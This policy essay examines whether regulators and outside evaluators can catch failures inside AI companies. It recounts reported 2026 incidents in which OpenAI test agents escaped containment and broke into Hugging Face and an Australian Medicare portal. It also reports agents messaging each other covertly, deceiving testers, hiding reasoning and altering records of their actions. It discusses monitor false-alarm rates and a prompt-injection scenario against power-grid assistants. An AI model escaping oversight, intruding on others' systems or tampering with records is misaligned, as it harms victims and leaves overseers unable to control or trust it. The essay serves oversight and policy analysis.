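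## Whether outside institutions can catch failures inside AI companies

In several of the most alarming security incidents of 2026, an AI company's own agents broke into another organisation's systems without being told to. A model that misbehaves during development doesn't fit what network security institutions or safety inspectors expect. The security institutions mostly expect human attackers, and the inspectors mostly expect equipment that fails without trying to get round its safeguards.

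### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

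Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company realised that the intruders were probably its agents and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly the following day.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents:

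- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the tests. The people on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after agents had crashed an internal service, staff found that someone had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

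The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the agents' messages or see why they mattered. OpenAI did report the software flaw behind the July outage to the software's maker on 6 July. The established system for reporting software vulnerabilities therefore worked, but it does not cover the behaviour of the agents that find them.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model that did most of the damage. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if on-call staff do not answer an alert quickly. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, and that their findings came out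 on the same day as OpenAI's report.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach of a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, a government agency, ran the website. The account draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into the Medicare portal. It saw unpublished statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The government's systems did not detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators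 to find out why.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. It took another month to tell Australia. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face two weeks before it told Services Australia about the portal.

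| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 19 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| OpenAI recognised its agents' role | 20 July, after 9 days | By 12 August, after 54 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | The same day | 10 September, 29 days later |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

The warning to Australia was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They treated it like any other report of a flaw and confirmed on 15 September that it was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

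The government could have been quicker, but its delays were a small part of the 97 days between the break-in and the public announcement. OpenAI sent its email only after 83 of those days had passed.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October. He said the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that this let it warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is a large improvement, but it is only one case, and the timing comes from the company itself.

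### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, as Reuters reported in December. After the Hugging Face attack, the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records for similar behaviour. According to Infobae, Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the search had found no similar cases involving Australian websites.

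This is reassuring only if the search would have found such cases. Anthropic, like OpenAI, chose what to look for in its own records, and the Australian government could not repeat the search. Both companies told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents. Until there is one, they largely decide what to disclose in Australia, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out.

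### Australia's Rapid Review

The Australian government commissioned a "rapid review" of the Medicare breach in September. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it kept the findings private. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations, which ask the government to:

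- consider making companies report AI safety incidents by a deadline, including misaligned behaviour and attacks by agents
- explore protections for developers and others who report incidents or near misses
- consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm

Laws against hacking usually require someone to have intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this one. A "failure to prevent" offence would deal with this difficulty because prosecutors would ask instead whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. Courts would have to decide what was reasonable while the technology and its safeguards were changing every few months.

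Much of this is tentative because "consider" and "explore" do not commit the government to a law, though it has separately announced that it will legislate for compulsory reporting. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed rules, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not decided whether directors or senior officers could be penalised. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because, he argues, the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

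Services Australia, which missed the breach, helped conduct the review. Its involvement gave the reviewers useful knowledge, but it is also a reason to publish the findings. Without them, nobody outside government can judge whether the recommendations address why the portal's operators failed to notice the breach.

A reporting deadline would also solve only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within three days of discovering the breach, the warning would have come 26 days sooner. But the breach would still have gone undiscovered for 54 days, unless the law had also required OpenAI to search its records.

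### Models that never reach the market

Many proposed safeguards apply when a company is about to release a model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

Testing released products would have been a poor substitute. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT, and found that models could become over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems. An inspector who saw only the finished product could have correctly concluded that it rarely behaved this way, and missed that the same model was much more dangerous in the laboratory. Companies need to run some tests without safeguards to learn what a model could do if someone removed them. But they can contain these tests better, and watch them at least as closely as they watch their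 products.

The European Commission must decide whether its powers cover this kind of testing. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, The Next Web reported, and the formal investigations it was planning in December would go further. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

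The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached other companies' live systems. The companies could reply that, in the Act, such testing means deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that nobody planned for the agents to leave. The exemption would also be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, the second OpenAI model involved, if it was on sale in Europe at the time. Other laws, such as those against hacking, apply regardless of the exemption.

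If the lawyers are right, a company could have more legal duties for a product with strong safeguards than for a more capable research model without them, which would give it a reason to keep its most dangerous models internal. The exemption is sensible for universities and small companies, which could not do much research if every experiment needed a regulator's attention. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for them and cover internal models only above a capability threshold. A size threshold would be less useful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was more capable.

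Britain has the same gap. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten weaknesses in how the country regulates AI. They include a lack of controls on training and internal use, no legal power for officials to access models, and no power to stop a dangerous one.

### Many organisations that depend on one model

A failure inside one AI company can also reach the public through its customers. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, even though they may look like separate defenders. Thapa and colleagues call this a common-mode risk, also known as the risk of common-cause failure. Anything else the organisations share, such as a cloud provider, a source of training data or a channel for updates, can create the same risk.

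Suppose 100 power companies each use an AI assistant, and each assistant has a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice during a heatwave. On average, one company gets bad advice, whether or not the assistants share a flaw. If the assistants fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail together is less than 1 in 10 million. If all 100 are copies of one model with one flaw, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together, leaving no neighbouring company with power to spare.

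Thapa and colleagues describe how such a failure might unfold. An attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired operator approves it. The switching puts more strain on neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the same wrong information. A flaw in the model could start the same sequence without an attacker.

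The usual oversight would probably miss this risk. Each power company could pass an audit, because nothing is wrong with its own use of the model. To catch the risk, a regulator would need to know which model every company uses and what would happen if it failed everywhere. Thapa and colleagues recommend mapping these dependencies, limiting what an assistant can do without human approval, and keeping procedures that work without the assistant.

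Using several models would help, but less than it seems, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes (Kim and colleagues). It would also cost more. A regulator could reasonably accept shared models for routine work and require a separate fallback for decisions that could cut off power or stop treatment.

### When several companies have to act together

The attack on Hugging Face involved more than two companies. The agents used four accounts on four other services, and they left their test environment through a flaw in another company's software. OpenAI had to find the owners, warn them and work out a response with them while it was still investigating. From 19 to 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were separately investigating the same incident without knowing it.

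Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how different organisations would respond together when prevention fails. Other fields have arrangements for this:

- **Health:** The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the World Health Organization about certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them.
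- **Nuclear power:** The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for the severity of accidents, so people in different countries do not have to argue about terms during an emergency.
- **Infrastructure:** In the United States, each essential sector has a lead federal agency that regularly brings its companies together.

Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, called a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans. Lessons from drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

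Comparing plans could reveal problems that nobody would find by reading each one separately. For example, an AI company might plan to study the computers its agents had taken over, while its cloud provider planned to wipe them immediately. Both plans are sensible on their own, but wiping the computers would destroy the evidence the AI company planned to study.

Companies would need a reason to take the registry seriously. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they don't act as promised. A bond might make promises more credible, but it would also give a company a reason to file vague plans, or to deny that the event in its plan had happened. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise commitments anyway, because these limit their freedom while most of the benefit goes to others.

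AI incidents are also harder to classify than reactor accidents or outbreaks. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June but did not recognise them as the start of an emergency, so a plan for a joint response might have gone unused. The registry still looks worth trying, because much of its value would come from simple things such as knowing whom to call. A direct contact in Canberra would have been more useful to OpenAI than a public mailbox, and one in San Francisco might have helped Hugging Face identify its intruders sooner.

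### Evaluators inside the company

Someone still has to notice the failure that triggers such a plan. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They could have questioned the decision not to stop OpenAI's test in June, and would not have been under the same pressure to finish it. But OpenAI's employees had already seen the warnings, so another observer would have helped only if they recognised the danger and could act on it. An embedded evaluator would need access to security alerts and the authority to pause a test or warn a potential victim without the company's permission.

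No team of people could review everything the agents do. Suppose a company runs a billion tests, of which 100 involve a real attempt to break out. An automatic monitor catches 90 of these and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts would be real. Staff who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss alerts, and an evaluator might do the same.

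OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But a monitor is easier to build for a past attack than for a future one. The models in the July incident wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the people testing them, but according to the insiders who spoke to Mills, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of what they had done. An outside body could make such tampering harder by keeping its own copy of the records and checking them with a different model.

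Companies reasonably object that this would put their secrets at risk. The records could contain training methods valuable to rivals or attack techniques useful to criminals, and a second copy gives thieves another target. As with audits, evaluators could work on the company's premises and send out only alerts, not the underlying records. The company should not be able to use confidentiality to block a warning to someone its agents are attacking.

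Expertise is scarcer than access, because the people who can recognise dangerous behaviour in a new model are mostly the ones AI companies want to hire. Governments could share the few evaluators they have. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain offers its AI Security Institute's services to the companies and other countries. One institute could not put staff in every frontier company, but it could train others and help them interpret unusual results.

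An evaluator who stays long enough to understand a company may also begin to think like its staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant, limits how long they can serve at one site. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did not stop the corrosion there. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood Research had a different weakness, because OpenAI chose the reviewers and brought them in only after the attack. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator or industry body assigned them in advance, as INPO assigns its inspectors, and companies could not reject the strict ones.

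Victims can sometimes provide the most independent check. Hugging Face had its own security team and AI tools, and it stopped the agents before OpenAI knew they had escaped. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Medicare portal was an old system that the government has since decided to replace. Nobody there noticed the intrusion. Organisations that miss an intrusion depend on the AI company, or on an evaluator inside it, to tell them.
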